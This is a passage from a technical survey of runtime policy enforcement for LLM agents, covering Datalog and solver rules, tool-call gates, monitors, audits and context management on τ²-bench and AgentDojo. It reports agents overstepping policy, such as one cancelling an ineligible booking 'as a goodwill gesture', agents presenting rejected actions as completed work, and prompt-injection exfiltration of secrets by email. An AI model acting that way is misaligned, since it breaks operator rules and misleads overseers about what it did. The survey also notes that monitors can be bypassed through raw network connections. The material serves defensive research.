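For rules about the origin of data, Palumbo and colleagues use Datalog, a logic language in which a rule can refer to itself. In simplified form, the email rule is:

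```
Deny(call)   :- SendsOutside(call), Untrusted(call), Secret(call).
Untrusted(x) :- FromOutside(x).
Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).
```

The first line blocks a call that meets all three conditions. The other two define the label "untrusted" and pass it from a document to the model's response, and from there to the email. A similar pair of lines does the same for secrets. Because any text in the context may influence the model, FORGE treats each response as depending on every message the model received. This is cautious, but it leads to false blocks, which are rejections of correct actions.

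Policies that block attacks can also stop the agent from completing tasks. Palumbo and colleagues measured both effects on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, using GPT-4o and a prompt that repeated the user's request. Without further protection, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 83.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it. A strict policy that blocked consequential actions once untrusted text had entered the context cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. With a finer policy that checked the origin of individual arguments, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

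Even a fine-grained rule can block legitimate actions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues let the agent pay only accounts that the user had named or had paid before. The agent made no transfers to an attacker's account, but it also couldn't pay a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

### What a check during the run can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it follows a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. Let $\sigma$ be a run, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps, and $\hat P(\sigma)$ the statement that the run is acceptable. The policy must meet three conditions:

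1. It judges each run separately, without reference to other possible runs.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If $\tau$ is an unacceptable beginning, then every continuation of it is unacceptable too: $\neg\hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg\hat P(\tau\sigma)$ for all $\sigma$.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps: $\neg\hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\; \neg\hat P(\sigma[..i])$.

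Policies of this kind are called safety properties, and each requires that some bad thing never happen. An example is "Never cancel a trip after the passenger has flown part of it." The policy "Every entitled passenger eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property because it fails the third condition. However long the agent has delayed, it could still issue the refund at the next step, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Schneider gives a similar example, in which a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it.

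Adding a deadline to the rule doesn't let a monitor guarantee a refund. A monitor could enforce "no more than ten steps without a refund" by stopping the agent after the tenth step, but the passenger would still have no refund. It couldn't enforce a limit of ten minutes, because time keeps passing after the agent stops. To make sure that refunds happen, an airline needs code that can take action, such as a nightly job that finds overdue refunds and either pays them or alerts a person.

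Schneider's limit doesn't apply to programs that analyze every possible path before a run starts, such as the plan verifier that He and colleagues used.

Rules about the origin of data conflict with the first condition. Whether an email leaks a secret depends on whether its text would have been different if the secret had been different, but a monitor can observe only one run. It can therefore enforce only a stricter rule, such as the Datalog rule above, which also blocks some harmless emails.

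Monitors combine easily, since an action goes ahead only if all of them allow it. A company can therefore split a long policy into short rules and give each to the department that understands it. But adding monitors can only block more actions, and a monitor that blocked every action would enforce every safety property.

Like the tool restrictions described earlier, a monitor has to cover every route to the forbidden effect. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries, but a program that opened a raw network connection would bypass it.

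### Ways of writing and running the rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule names a trigger, a check and a response. In this language, a rule that sends large refunds to a person could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check refund_above(500)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent calls `issue_refund`, code evaluates the check. If the check is true, a person decides whether the call goes ahead. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have a language model reconsider. The outcome can still vary between runs if a language model reconsiders.

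Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a robot agent doing household tasks. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the tasks in a hazard category, such as tasks that would break something. With the rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took about one to three milliseconds.

The results for a coding agent are less clear. Wang and colleagues report that the rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs. Their table shows that the agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, and that the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if we exclude two categories in which inspection showed that the programs didn't contain the requested flaw. Human reviewers then let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless. Without that review, the rules would have wrongly blocked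 about one in six of the programs they flagged. The rules came from descriptions of the same risks that the test covered, so the test doesn't show how they would handle unforeseen ones.

FORGE evaluates Datalog rules against a graph of everything the agent has read and done. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, with four runs per task, it raised average success across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 74.7% to 81.5%. The share of tasks solved in all four runs rose from 58.0% to 67.3%. On the retail tasks, where the agents already did better, these two measures rose by only one and three percentage points. The median policy decision took less than a millisecond.

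Some of the airline differences are probably chance. GPT-5.2 solved 14 more of the 50 tasks in every run, but the code blocked no calls on four of those. Gemini solved four fewer, and the code blocked no calls on any of those four. Task success also misses some violations. In 17 retail runs without enforcement, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs still received full marks.

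Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, use a solver called Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It permits a call if

$$\text{Policy} \land \text{Facts} \land \text{Allowed(call)}$$

can be true. Otherwise the harness blocks the call and shows the model a smallest set of statements that contradict each other. After three failed attempts to find another plan, the agent hands control back to the user. The solver is deterministic, but GPT-4o extracts the facts from the conversation, so the check as a whole can give different decisions for the same conversation.

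On the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the solver reduced the share of invalid database changes from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Average success was about the same. The agent became more consistent: its success rate fell by 26% when it had to succeed on four runs in a row instead of one, compared with 40% without the solver. These results may be optimistic, because Winston and colleagues found and fixed some gaps in their rules by running the same benchmark.

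The solver looks for any values that make the statements consistent, so if nobody has supplied the customer's insurance status, it may set the customer to insured and permit the cancellation. Datalog treats a missing fact as false. That is safe for a rule that blocks calls without a recorded approval, but dangerous for a rule that blocks emails containing untrusted text, because an email whose untrusted text was never labeled would be sent.

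All of these systems must intercept calls somewhere in the harness, and Palumbo and colleagues had to build a separate connection for each agent framework. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, is meant to make this unnecessary. It defines standard hooks, the points where outside code can step in, so that a company can use one set of policies on different agent platforms. Mandl and colleagues describe the hooks as connecting the agent to a "Guardian" that can allow, deny, modify, escalate or defer an action. The standard doesn't specify where in a process the checks belong, and OWASP's description includes no measurements of its effect.

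### Errors in translation

A gate applies a mistaken rule as faithfully as a correct one, so the translation from prose to code needs its own tests. Winston and colleagues first had a language model translate the airline policy directly, which produced code full of syntax errors. Feeding the errors back to the model gave 50–60 lines that ran but left out essential rules. A commercial tool from Amazon then produced about 600 lines that covered around 95% of the policy, as judged by another language model. One of its rules was

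$$\text{booked within 24 hours} \Rightarrow \text{may cancel}$$

This permits early cancellations but doesn't forbid late ones, so the solver let both through. A human reader fills in the "only if" without noticing. For code, the rule has to list every ground for cancelling and exclude everything else:

$$\text{may cancel} \iff \neg\,\text{flown} \land (\text{within 24 h} \lor \text{airline cancelled} \lor \text{business} \lor (\text{insured} \land \text{covered reason}))$$

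Winston and colleagues ended up reviewing and correcting the rules by hand.

Translating a policy into code can also make it too strict. Yu and colleagues used the open model gemma-4-26B to extract rules from the τ²-bench policies, and 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules could not work as written. One rule was meant to make the agent verify a customer's identity before doing anything else. It blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two lookup tools it needed for the verification, so no conversation could get past it. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read data. A larger model made the same kinds of errors, including six rules out of 91 that relied on arguments the tools didn't have.

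Ordinary code can find these faults by comparing each rule with the tools' schemas. Other faults appear only in use, so Yu and colleagues replay their rules over traces recorded without a gate and look for rules that would have refused calls in successful runs. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in those runs. Someone still has to read the refused calls, because a successful run may contain a real violation.

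Other methods test the generated code more thoroughly, but they still rely on a language model for what the code is checked against. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) turns policy documents into guard code for each tool. According to Yu and colleagues, the system rewrites each guard until it passes tests based on examples from a language model, so the tests cover only the cases the model generated. *interwhen* (2026) goes further by proving mathematically that the code matches a formal specification. But a language model also writes the specification, and if it misreads the policy, the proven code will contain the same error.

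The wording of the policy also matters. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the household robot, the rules caught 95.6% of the hazardous tasks in the test. But o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking the translation from document to rules in both directions. Every requirement in the document should have at least one rule, and every rule should have a basis in the document. The first check finds omissions, and the second finds restrictions that the translator invented.

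### Conflicting and missing rules

Suppose the airline cancels the second flight of a trip after the passenger has taken the first. One sentence of the policy allows a cancellation and another forbids it. FORGE resolves such conflicts by letting a denial override any permission. If no rule applies, it uses a default that the developers set. For tools that change records, the safer default is to refuse.

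Both conventions make the decision predictable, but neither shows what the airline wants, which for this passenger is a transfer to a person. It is better to find the conflicts before the agent goes into use. *MANTRA* builds two formal versions of the same manual and uses a solver to search for a sequence of actions on which they differ. A person can then decide which version is right, or whether the manual is unclear. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a language model to turn policies into workflows. It warns that these workflows can copy errors from the original policy or add restrictions it doesn't contain, and calls for the policy's owners to review them.

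### Rules that need judgment

Code can't decide whether a request is "reasonable" or "urgent" until someone defines those terms. Some definitions are easy. For example, an airline might treat a request as urgent if the flight leaves within 24 hours. That rule will misclassify some requests, but it will treat identical cases the same way every time.

When no definition is good enough for code to apply, the rule can call a language model to make the judgment. Palumbo and colleagues did this for a personal assistant that was allowed to tell a manager when its user was free but not why the user was busy. The assistant's first draft mentioned medical appointments and a family dinner, so the model rejected it. The second draft gave only the times. But a model may overlook a cleverly worded phrase, and each miss would breach the user's privacy.

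The remaining option is to have a person make the judgment and have code check that they made it. For example, an airline's policy might let staff waive a fee in cases of "reasonable hardship". Code can work out the fee and confirm that the customer has given a reason. It then queues the case for an employee and allows the waiver only once that employee's approval is in the database. Palumbo and colleagues use a similar rule to keep an agent from sharing details of an unreleased product until a vice president approves. The agent can't get around the rule by rephrasing its request, because only the recorded approval satisfies the rule.

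An approval should cover one specific action. In FORGE's airline rules, a customer's confirmation counts wherever it occurs in the conversation and isn't tied to a particular reservation. A "yes" to changing one reservation could therefore satisfy the confirmation rule for cancelling another. An approval record that contains the reservation number, the action, the amount and an expiry time prevents this.

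### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, time out or lose its connection to the database. The harness must then either allow the call (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). OSSASAI, a little-known checklist of security controls, makes "Fail Secure" mandatory, which in practice usually means refusing. Refusing makes sense for cancellations and refunds because a wrong refusal causes a delay, while a wrong approval may be irreversible. Failing open would also give attackers a reason to make the check crash.

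Allowing the call can make sense for a harmless lookup, such as a public flight timetable, but less so for customer records, since reading them can expose private data even if the call changes nothing.

The harness should report a crash differently from a rejection. If the agent receives the same message for both, it may tell a passenger who is entitled to cancel that the policy forbids it. A separate message, such as "The check is unavailable; no decision has been made", lets the agent explain the delay or transfer the passenger. The harness should also save the time of the request. Otherwise a passenger who asks to cancel 23 hours after booking could lose the right to do so because the check was down for two hours.

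## Checking tool calls before they run

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu define a gate as a function:

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The function changes no records and calls no language model. If it rejects the call, the harness skips the tool and puts the reason in the context in place of the tool's result. If there are several gates, the harness runs them in order and stops at the first rejection. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness with a third outcome, in which a person decides whether to run the call.

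A gate needs more than a tool call's arguments to enforce most of a typical policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) classifies 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy and finds that 29 depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup.

### One forbidden cancellation

In task 48 of τ²-bench's airline set, a customer wants to cancel a booking and claims to have made it that morning. The record shows that the booking is 13 days old, according to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page for the FORGE software.

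Without a gate, the model may accept the claim and propose a call to `cancel_reservation`. The tool doesn't check the policy. It sets the reservation's status to "cancelled" and returns the updated record. The agent then tells the customer that the cancellation went through. The trace looks like that of a legitimate cancellation, with valid arguments, a normal result and no error. Someone would have to compare the booking date with the policy to notice the problem.

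With a gate, the harness first passes the proposed call to the function. The function reads the booking date, finds that the 24-hour window has closed and no other ground applies, and returns a rejection with the reason. The reservation stays unchanged, and the model has the reason in its context, so it can explain it to the customer. In tests with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, the agent solved this task in all 16 runs with gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

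Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures on the airline tasks left the database in the wrong state without any tool error. That figure covers every kind of wrong end state, so it can include ordinary mistakes as well as policy violations. A harness that reruns a task after a tool error would not rerun any of these.

### Fifty airline tasks with four gates

For their main experiment, Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand:

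- The cancellation gate rejects cancellations that the policy doesn't allow.
- The baggage gate rejects updates that charge the wrong price for bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate rejects any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate rejects changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

If a gate crashed, the harness allowed the call. The agents ran all 50 airline tasks with and without the gates, while gpt-4.1 played the customer. τ²-bench scores a run by repeating its calls on a fresh copy of the database. That copy had no gates, so the researchers deleted the rejected calls from the log before scoring. Otherwise, the scoring program might have carried out cancellations that the gates had blocked.

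| Agent | Runs per task | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new seeds | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The second experiment with gpt-4o-mini used different seeds (the numbers from which software generates its random choices) and three times as many runs. It gave almost the same gain, so the first result wasn't due to lucky seeds. Its interval is no narrower, because both experiments used the same 50 tasks. The researchers wrote the gates for the policy that these tasks test, and did not try them on new tasks. Nobody repeated the gpt-5.2 experiment, and the lower end of its interval is close to zero.

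### Where the extra successes came from

A gate can affect a run only if it rejects a call. Let $f$ be the share of tasks in which some gate rejected at least one call. The total gain is then

$$\Delta = f\,\Delta_{\text{rejected}} + (1-f)\,\Delta_{\text{other}}$$

where the two terms on the right contain the gains on tasks with and without rejections.

For gpt-4o-mini, gates rejected calls in 26 of the 50 tasks. Successes on those tasks rose from 18 to 43 out of 130 runs, a gain of 19.2 percentage points. On the other 24 tasks, they rose from 56 to 62 out of 120 runs, a gain of 5.0 points. The tasks with rejections therefore account for 10.0 points of the overall 12.4-point gain, and the remaining 2.4 points are probably chance. For gpt-5.2, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks with rejections and fell slightly on the rest.

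The formula also shows how the choice of tasks can inflate the result. The same runs of gpt-4o-mini gave a gain of 30 points on eight tasks selected because they tempt the agent to break the policy.

An agent can also pass many of the airline tasks by refusing. In 24 of the 50 tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*). An agent that never changed a record could therefore pass up to 48% of the tasks, and pass them in every run, which is more than gpt-4o-mini achieved with gates.

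When Yu and colleagues added their gate to an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B, success on the airline tasks rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the average number of changes the agent made per run fell from 1.65 to 0.11. Most of the changes it made without the gate had broken the policy, so blocking them was right, but the higher score doesn't show that the agent could carry out a permitted change. A team that tests a gate should report success separately for requests the agent should grant and requests it should refuse.

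### A higher average and a lower variance

The share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini solved in all five runs, pass^5, rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. Part of this rise comes from the higher average success rate, pass^1, since an agent that succeeds more often is also more likely to succeed five times in a row. The ratio of pass^5 to pass^1, which shows how much of the average remains when all five runs must succeed, rose from 0.27 to 0.62.

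The ratio is not a pure measure of variance either. If an agent had the same chance of success $p$ on every task, the ratio would be $p^4$, which also rises with the average. The published figures for two runs allow a direct calculation. Since pass^1 is the mean of $p$ over the tasks and pass^2 is the mean of $p^2$,

$$\text{pass}^1 - \text{pass}^2 = \mathbb{E}[p] - \mathbb{E}[p^2] = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

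which is the average run-to-run variance of success on a task.

| gpt-4o-mini | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^5 | pass^5 / pass^1 | Run-to-run variance | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 0.27 | 0.128 | 0.49 |
| Four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 26.0% | 0.62 | 0.088 | 0.65 |

The last column is one minus four times the variance, the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. The gates raised the average and cut run-to-run variance by about a third. One gate did both on task 48, which the agent almost always failed without the gate and always solved with it. Variance would fall even more if a gate took a task from succeeding in half its runs to succeeding in all of them.

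### Auditing each gate

Reddy and colleagues compared every rejected call with the benchmark's correct solution for the task. They counted a rejection as a false block if the solution contained that call, and as correct otherwise. The audit covered the four gates and a fifth candidate, which restricts changes to basic economy bookings. They also removed one gate at a time from the set of five and measured average success again.

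| Gate | Rejections | Correct | False blocks | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Read first | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 |

The set of gates that produced the 12.4-point gain included a baggage gate that was nearly always wrong. Because this gate was deterministic, it blocked the same legitimate requests every time.

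Removing any gate except the cancellation gate raised success, and Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. The removal results are weak support for this. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only two points, though other gates may have caught some of the same calls. Removing the passenger gate raised success by four points even though all nine of its rejections were correct, which suggests that chance played a large part. A set of six gates also did better than the main four, with 46.0% success. Running the agent with only the cancellation gate would test the conclusion more directly.

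The number of rejections limits what an audit can establish. If a gate makes no false blocks in $n$ independent rejections, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of false blocks is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives 1.8% for the cancellation gate and 28% for the passenger gate. The real limits are higher because an agent that repeats a blocked call produces rejections that are not independent.

A team can audit its own gates as follows:

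1. Replay each gate over traces recorded without gates, and count the runs in which it would have rejected a call. This shows how many runs it could affect.
2. Replay it over known correct solutions. Each rejection is either a false block or a mistake in the solution.
3. Run the agent with the gates, record every rejection by gate, and have a person who knows the policy judge the doubtful ones.
4. Examine a sample of the calls that the gates allowed, to find violations they missed.
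5. Correct or remove the inaccurate gates, then measure success and violations on tasks that nobody used while writing the rules.
6. Repeat the audit when the model, the policy or the tools change.

Zhang and colleagues followed the second step with 16 airline rules that a language model had derived from the policy document. The rules allowed all 49 database changes in the correct solutions. In an older version of the tasks, they correctly rejected one change, because the benchmark's solution cancelled a booking that met none of the policy's conditions. When the model derived rules from the same document again, with a slightly different vocabulary, the new set rejected ten of the 49 correct changes.

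Comparing a gate with a second set of rules can miss errors that both contain. Yu and colleagues replayed their airline gate over recorded runs, and a separate, hand-written set of rules agreed with all 228 of its rejections. But both stopped basic economy passengers from changing cabins on the same flights, which the policy permits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed the mistake when it reviewed a sample of the rejections against the full policy. The model was also unreliable, however. In another check of 160 calls, it disagreed with the hand-written rules 77 times and had the facts wrong in 30 of those cases.

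The last step is included because a gate that works well for one model may hinder another. Reddy and colleagues chose their four gates using gpt-4o-mini. On three tasks with gpt-5.2, gates rejected calls and success fell.

### Where tools already enforce their rules

Gates add little when the tools already check the rules, as many of τ²-bench's retail tools do. Reddy and colleagues ran eight retail tasks with and without gates. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them. The difference could be due to chance, but they trace most of it to a bug in a gate, which kept rejecting calls even after the agent had corrected them and the tool would have accepted them.

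They also tried a gate on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use in which bad calls usually return errors. The gate rejected nothing in 200 tasks. Success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it, a difference due to chance.

Even the retail tools leave some rules unchecked, such as the one that requires the customer's confirmation before a change. Yu and colleagues tested an agent based on gemma-4-26B on all 114 retail tasks, four times each. Their gate barely changed average success, which was 52.4% without it and 50.2% with it. But it reduced the number of successful runs containing a violation from 52 of 239 to 11 of 229. In most of the 52, the agent made a second change after a single "yes". If one confirmation may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the gate made little difference to the number of successful runs without violations.

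### What the agent does after a rejection

A rejection prevents one action, but the rest of the run still depends on the model. In one of the airline runs by Zhang and colleagues, the gate rejected an ineligible cancellation and listed the grounds that the policy accepts. The agent explained to the customer why each one did not apply, and passed the task. In task 39, by contrast, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly made calls that the gate rejected, never found a permitted alternative, and failed all five runs.

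Newer models can get stuck in the same way when a tool rejects a call. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Grok 4.6 only had to report an order's status. The agent asked for a PIN it didn't need, and the simulated customer invented one. The agent submitted it 18 times and got the same authentication error each time, until the run hit its ten-minute limit. A harness can prevent this by counting identical rejected calls and passing the case to a person after two or three.

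The timing of the rejection message matters too. In a separate set of simulated office projects, Zhang and colleagues' harness reported a rejection only at the next turn. Qwen3.6-35B's replies presented 70 of 86 rejected actions as completed work. When the harness reported rejections in the same turn, none of 89 replies did so.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the reason given in the rejection message rather than from the block. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of the block and the reason separately on 278 tasks from τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom settings, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Some rejection messages said only that the call had not run, while others named the broken rule and gave a hint.

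| | No gate | Bare rejection | Rejection with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Rejected actions later carried out correctly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Giving reasons for rejections reduced repeated attempts and helped the agents recover, although recovery remained rare. The two-point difference in success between rejections with and without reasons could be due to chance. The gate did not raise success in this test, probably because there was little for it to prevent. Sankar and colleagues could identify forbidden calls that had changed a record in only 28 of the 1,390 runs without the gate. Each task ran once per condition, so the test doesn't measure run-to-run variance.

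Code can sometimes also find a permitted version of a rejected call. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and searched for small corrections to 252 calls that the gate had rejected because of one of their arguments. The search found a provably allowed version of 88 calls, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these corrections changed the destination of a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the experiment, so the agents never received its suggestions.

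Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would produce the same gain as the gates. They argue that it couldn't help in cases like task 48, where the model has been misled about the facts. Zhang and colleagues offer partial evidence on this question. They gave Qwen3-235B the same airline rules in four ways, with two runs of each of the 50 tasks:

| How the rules reached the agent | Average success | Solved in both runs | Forbidden changes carried out |
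|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document only | 39% | 26% | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules added to tool results | 52% | 40% | 4 |
| Warning, after which a repeated call runs | 49% | 34% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 44% | 0 |

The last three rows are too close in average success to rank, so much of that gain may come from better information. But only the gate stopped every forbidden change. In one run with warnings, the customer insisted that a colleague had already approved the cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the booking didn't qualify but cancelled it anyway "as a goodwill gesture".

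### Results on newer models

Recent models still break the airline policy. He and colleagues counted 11 violations by Claude Opus 4.6 and 28 by Claude Haiku 4.5 when each model ran the 50 tasks once without gates. Opus reached the correct result in 64% of the tasks, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52%. The benchmark therefore gave a full score to six runs that contained a violation.

Three other groups measured how gates changed repeated success on the airline tasks. Their user simulators and rules differed, so each row is best read as a separate comparison.

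| Agent | Source | Average success, without → with gate | Solved in every run, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Palumbo and colleagues | 63.0% → 77.5% | 34% → 62% (4 runs) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Palumbo and colleagues | 78.5% → 86.0% | 64% → 72% (4 runs) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Palumbo and colleagues | 82.5% → 81.0% | 76% → 68% (4 runs) |
| gemma-4-26B | Yu and colleagues | 39.2% → 47.6% | 20% → 32% (5 runs) |
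| Qwen3-235B | Zhang and colleagues | 39.0% → 54.0% | 26% → 44% (2 runs) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Zhang and colleagues | 73.0% → 75.5% | 56% → 52% (4 runs) |

The GPT-5.2 result supports the unreplicated result from Reddy and colleagues, who started from nearly the same baseline. Across their three models, Palumbo and colleagues found 33 task-model pairs in which the gate blocked a call. For those pairs, average success rose by 31 points, and the share solved in all four runs rose by 46 points.

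How much a gate helps depends mainly on how often the agent attempts something the rules forbid. When Zhang and colleagues checked ungated runs against their rules, they found a forbidden change in 24% of Qwen3-235B's runs but only 3.5% of Qwen3.6-35B's. Qwen3.6-35B made wrong changes in 57 of 200 runs, and in most of these it used a permitted tool with a wrong argument, such as the wrong flight or payment method. A gate that checks only whether the policy permits a change will not catch these mistakes.

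## Controlling what the agent reads and remembers

Whether the model picks the right flight or payment method depends partly on what is in its context. Code can control what enters the context, where it appears and when the harness removes it. This control also limits how much the contexts of two runs differ.

### Irrelevant text and scattered requests

A model can overlook a fact in its context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found models underuse information in the middle of a long context. Models also do worse as the input grows, even when it contains everything they need. Old search results and descriptions of unused tools lengthen the input.

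Models with the same official context limit can differ widely in how well they find information in long texts. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find particular passages. On texts of a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens. These scores are averages and do not measure variance.

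The evidence on variance is better for requests that arrive in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In one condition, the model got the whole problem in a single message. In another, a simulated user opened with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then revealed at most one more fact per turn. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition.

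From the ten scores $S$, on a scale from 0 to 100, Laban and colleagues calculate best-case ability, or aptitude, and the spread between runs, or unreliability:

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

When the instructions arrived in pieces, average scores fell by 39%. Aptitude fell by only 16%, but unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the tasks, but not dependably. They kept 95% of their original scores when all the pieces came in one message, so rewording the instructions wasn't the main cause. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that every task took fewer than 20,000 tokens, so length wasn't the main cause either.

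Part of the contrast comes from how aptitude and reliability are calculated. Four of the six kinds of task are pass-or-fail, and with the usual way of interpolating percentiles, two successes in ten runs give such a task an aptitude of 100. A drop from ten successes to two therefore counts entirely as a loss of reliability.

Lowering the temperature did little to make these conversations more reliable. Reducing GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the whole instruction came in one message, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when it came in pieces. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability did not fall at all when the instruction came in pieces. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on their own wrong answers. An airline agent could likewise assume that a refund goes to the customer's usual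 card, and keep assuming so after the customer has named another.

Newer models still have this weakness. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. That figure doesn't separate lower ability from greater spread between runs. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the four pass-or-fail tasks five times per instruction. They also tried using an extra model call to rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction before the main model answered. In the table, "mixed" is the share of instructions with both successes and failures across the five runs.

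| Model | One message | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% success, 17% mixed | 53.6%, 46% mixed | 73.9%, 31% mixed |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% success, 9% mixed | 48.5%, 53% mixed | 72.6%, 37% mixed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% success, 11% mixed | 60.8%, 44% mixed | 81.9%, 30% mixed |

For GPT-5.2 with one message, the table uses the mean of the four task scores because the averages Liu and colleagues report (92.7% success and 15% mixed) don't match those scores.

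Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a milder version of the effect when models answered questions using documents from a search. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, answers were 11.7% worse on average when the question came in pieces. Unreliability rose by 47%, while the best runs were about as good either way.

A model's earlier replies may mislead it, but removing them all raised scores only slightly in one study. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set, longer filler text gave the same gain, so the content of the replies mattered more than their length. Among 237 conversations that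 had gone badly, 64% contained at least one reply whose removal raised the score, but most single removals changed nothing. A harness that deletes all of the model's earlier replies would therefore discard a lot of harmless text.

### Rebuilding the context from a template

Instead of only adding text to the end of the context, a harness can rebuild it at every step from stored information:

$$C_{k+1} = T(P, Q_k, D_k, L_k)$$

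Here $P$ is the policy text, $Q_k$ the customer's requests so far, $D_k$ the relevant database records and $L_k$ the last few messages. The template $T$ is code that always writes these parts in the same order. For the airline, the result might look like this:

```
Rules      Cancellation policy, current version
Requests   1. Cancel A7K2QX, refund to original card   (open)
           2. Add one bag to M3P9TR                    (done)
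Records    A7K2QX: economy, no insurance, booked 3 days ago, not flown
Recent     Last two messages
```

Two runs that look up the customer and the reservation in different orders end up with the same records in the same place. Only the recent messages differ, and these soon drop out of the context.

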